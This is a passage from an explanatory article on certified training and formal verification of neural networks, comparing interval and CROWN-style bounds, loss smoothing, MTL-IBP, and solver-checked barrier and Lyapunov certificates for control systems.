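|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

Intervals did best in both columns, though the pattern has exceptions. For example, on a small network trained on pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1 per cent and intervals certified 40.4 per cent.

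hBox is provably tighter than intervals for every network, so the best network for hBox must be at least as good as the best one for intervals. The fault lies with the optimisation, because gradient descent didn't find the best hBox network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the continuity and sensitivity of the bounds.

A bound is continuous if a tiny change in the network's weights can change it only slightly. CROWN's bounds are not continuous. Take a network that computes max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For w near zero, the true minimum is 1. CROWN replaces the max with a straight line below it, using 0 if x + w extends further below zero than above it, and x + w if it extends further above. As w rises past zero, the line switches and the bound drops from 1 to 0. The gradient just before the drop can't be used to predict it. Interval arithmetic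 gives a bound of exactly 1 on both sides of zero.

Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, each bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ between jumps, and sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. It is 1 for intervals and hBox, so their bounds consist of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN, it can reach 6M² in a network with two hidden layers of M neurons, or 60,000 for M = 100. The actual degree may be lower, but functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

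To separate the effects of tightness and continuity, Jovanović and colleagues loosened the interval bounds on the MNIST network. One version widened every interval by the same amount and stayed continuous. Others widened each interval by that amount or less, which made the bounds tighter but introduced jumps. At one setting, the continuous version certified 80.0 per cent. A version with few jumps certified 81.8 per cent, so the extra tightness outweighed a little discontinuity, but the version with the most jumps certified only 57.0 per cent. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but each repair tended to damage another property, and none of the modified bounds outperformed interval bounds.

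### Later attempts to train with tight bounds

If the jumps and local optima are the problem, smoothing the training loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the network's weights, which removes the jumps and makes the local optima shallower. The amount of smoothing matters, much as k does in a soft minimum. In one test, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local optimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

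They used DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN. They checked all the finished networks with the same strong verifier, whereas Jovanović and colleagues had certified each network with the bound it was trained on. The table gives the share of images certified.

| Dataset and allowed change per pixel | Intervals, ordinary training | DeepPoly, ordinary training | DeepPoly, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
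| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, the tighter bound gave better results than intervals for small changes to the image, but intervals were still better for large ones. A version of the method that needs less computation, because it averages gradients at just two randomly shifted settings of the weights, worked on larger networks. For changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified 59.3 per cent on a network with 1.25 million parameters, compared with 56.4 per cent for MTL-IBP, one of the best interval-based methods. DeepPoly needed too much computation for a network with 17 million parameters, where MTL-IBP reached 63.2 per cent.

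MTL-IBP gets its results by giving up soundness during training. Its loss is a weighted average of the loss computed from the interval bound, which overestimates the worst case, and the loss on the most damaging image a search can find, which underestimates it. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, training on intervals alone gave 67.5 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 56.0 per cent certified accuracy. MTL-IBP raised these figures to 78.8 and 63.2 per cent. The interval bound was so conservative that it limited what the network could learn. The unsound loss causes no false certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

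This approach still led the field in 2026. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) improves it by also training the network to imitate the internal features of a second network trained only against attacks. Certifiable networks are still less accurate on ordinary images than networks trained only against attacks.

The size of that loss depends on how much certification is required, so comparing methods by a single result each can be misleading. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned each method for many combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy and compared the results across the whole range. It found less progress in recent years than published results had suggested, especially for large changes to the image. MTL-IBP was generally better for strong certification, while SABR,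 which computes intervals over only part of the allowed range, was better for high ordinary accuracy.

### Checking the exact constraint afterwards

Training on an unsound surrogate is even easier to justify for a single trajectory, because the exact check is simple. Finding the true minimum of 100 waypoint margins takes 99 comparisons. If that minimum is positive, the trajectory is safe at those waypoints, regardless of how the solver found it.

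An exact check can also end the search earlier, because a trajectory can be safe many updates before the surrogate reaches its threshold. In the robot-arm runs of Damera and colleagues, sparsemax typically produced a safe trajectory after one or two updates but needed 10 to 20 to reach its threshold. The sound log-sum-exp score typically produced one after about 5 to 20 updates and reached its threshold after about 13 to 29.

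Even the plain log-sum-exp score, which is unsound, produced a safe trajectory at some point in 93 of 96 runs, usually by the sixth or seventh update. But the solver kept reducing effort after that, which often made the trajectory unsafe again. In 40-second tasks that started from the deeper violation, at least half of the final trajectories were unsafe. Anyone using an unsound score this way should check every update and save the trajectories that pass.

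Exact checking is harder when a guarantee must cover every starting state or every policy in a box of parameters, because no program can test infinitely many cases. A proof then needs a bound that holds for all of them. A test on samples, such as the held-out test in HC-RLHF, can support only a statistical guarantee.

Soundness also matters when a surrogate runs throughout operation. A safety filter on a moving robot has milliseconds to choose a control, so if an unsound barrier allows an unsafe one, a later check would come too late to stop it.

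### Learned certificates and the solvers that check them

Engineers can use a second neural network, called a certificate, to prove that a policy is safe throughout a region of states. They train the certificate on a smooth loss, and a solver then checks whether it satisfies the exact conditions everywhere in the region.

A barrier certificate is a function h that is non-negative at every allowed starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Along the system's motion, it must also satisfy the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −αh, so a system that starts in an allowed state can never reach an unsafe one. A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step by at least a fixed fraction of its value. The system therefore can't leave a region where V is below some level ρ, provided it can't jump out of the area under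 study.

The usual training loss adds up the violations of these conditions at sampled states. A loss of zero proves nothing about the states in between. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a loop between a learner and a solver:

1. The learner trains a candidate certificate on the sampled states.
2. The solver searches the whole state space for a state that breaks one of the conditions.
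3. If it finds one, it returns "sat" and the learner uses that state as a counterexample in the next round.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, it returns "unsat", and the certificate is valid.

The smooth loss therefore needs to be useful but does not have to be sound. The result still depends on the model of the system, which here comes from data recorded along a single trajectory. The proof assumes those data are varied enough to determine the dynamics.

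### How a solver covers infinitely many states

α,β-CROWN is a widely used verifier that extends the CROWN bounds. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, it first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes a bound over the whole region. If that bound is too loose to settle the question, it splits the region into smaller boxes and bounds each one, a procedure called branch and bound.

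Splitting reduces conservatism but takes more computing time. Suppose the solver must prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0.05. Interval arithmetic treats x² and x as independent, so over the whole range it gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. If the solver divides the range into 32 equal pieces, the lowest bound is about 0.02 and the proof succeeds. In six dimensions, 32 pieces per side would make about a billion boxes. α,β-CROWN needs far fewer because its bounds are tighter and it splits only the boxes that fail. It can process tens of thousands of boxes on a graphics processor.

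Wording the condition carefully also avoids rejecting valid certificates. The solver works on boxes, but a Lyapunov function V has to decrease only where it is below ρ. The tutorial therefore has the solver prove that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state stays in the box. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box would reject many valid certificates because of corners that the system never reaches.

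In continuous-time systems, a small region around the target needs separate treatment because V and its rate of change both approach zero there, so even a tight bound can't prove a strict decrease. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) excludes the states where V is below a small value from the proof. The proof then guarantees that the system enters this region and stays there, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that it settles exactly at the target.

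### Failure rates and running times

Verifying a network exactly is NP-complete, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a solver can run out of time without an answer. When α,β-CROWN reaches its time limit, it returns an inconclusive result, and the engineer has no certificate even if the system is safe.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a method that trains a certificate on whole sets of states instead of samples. The loss is sound, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid and no separate check is needed. The method succeeded in every training run on all the benchmarks. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training a certificate and checking it with a solver, succeeded in 70 per cent of runs on a six-dimensional system and 80 per cent on an eight-dimensional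 one.

Training on bounds can help even when a solver does the final check. The bounds of α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so a network can train directly on them. The tutorial divides the state space into boxes, penalises each box whose lower bound is negative, and splits the boxes where training makes no progress. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Splitting the boxes keeps the bounds fairly tight during training, which limits the kind of conservatism that plain intervals impose on image classifiers.

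The slowest step depends on the kind of check. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, is linear within each of many small regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) lists the regions that matter for the certificate and checks the conditions in each. Listing them took most of the time. Within the check, a general-purpose logic solver always took longer than numerical optimisation. The method therefore runs the optimisation first and skips the logic solver if the optimisation finds a violation, or if the system is linear and the optimisation alone can decide.
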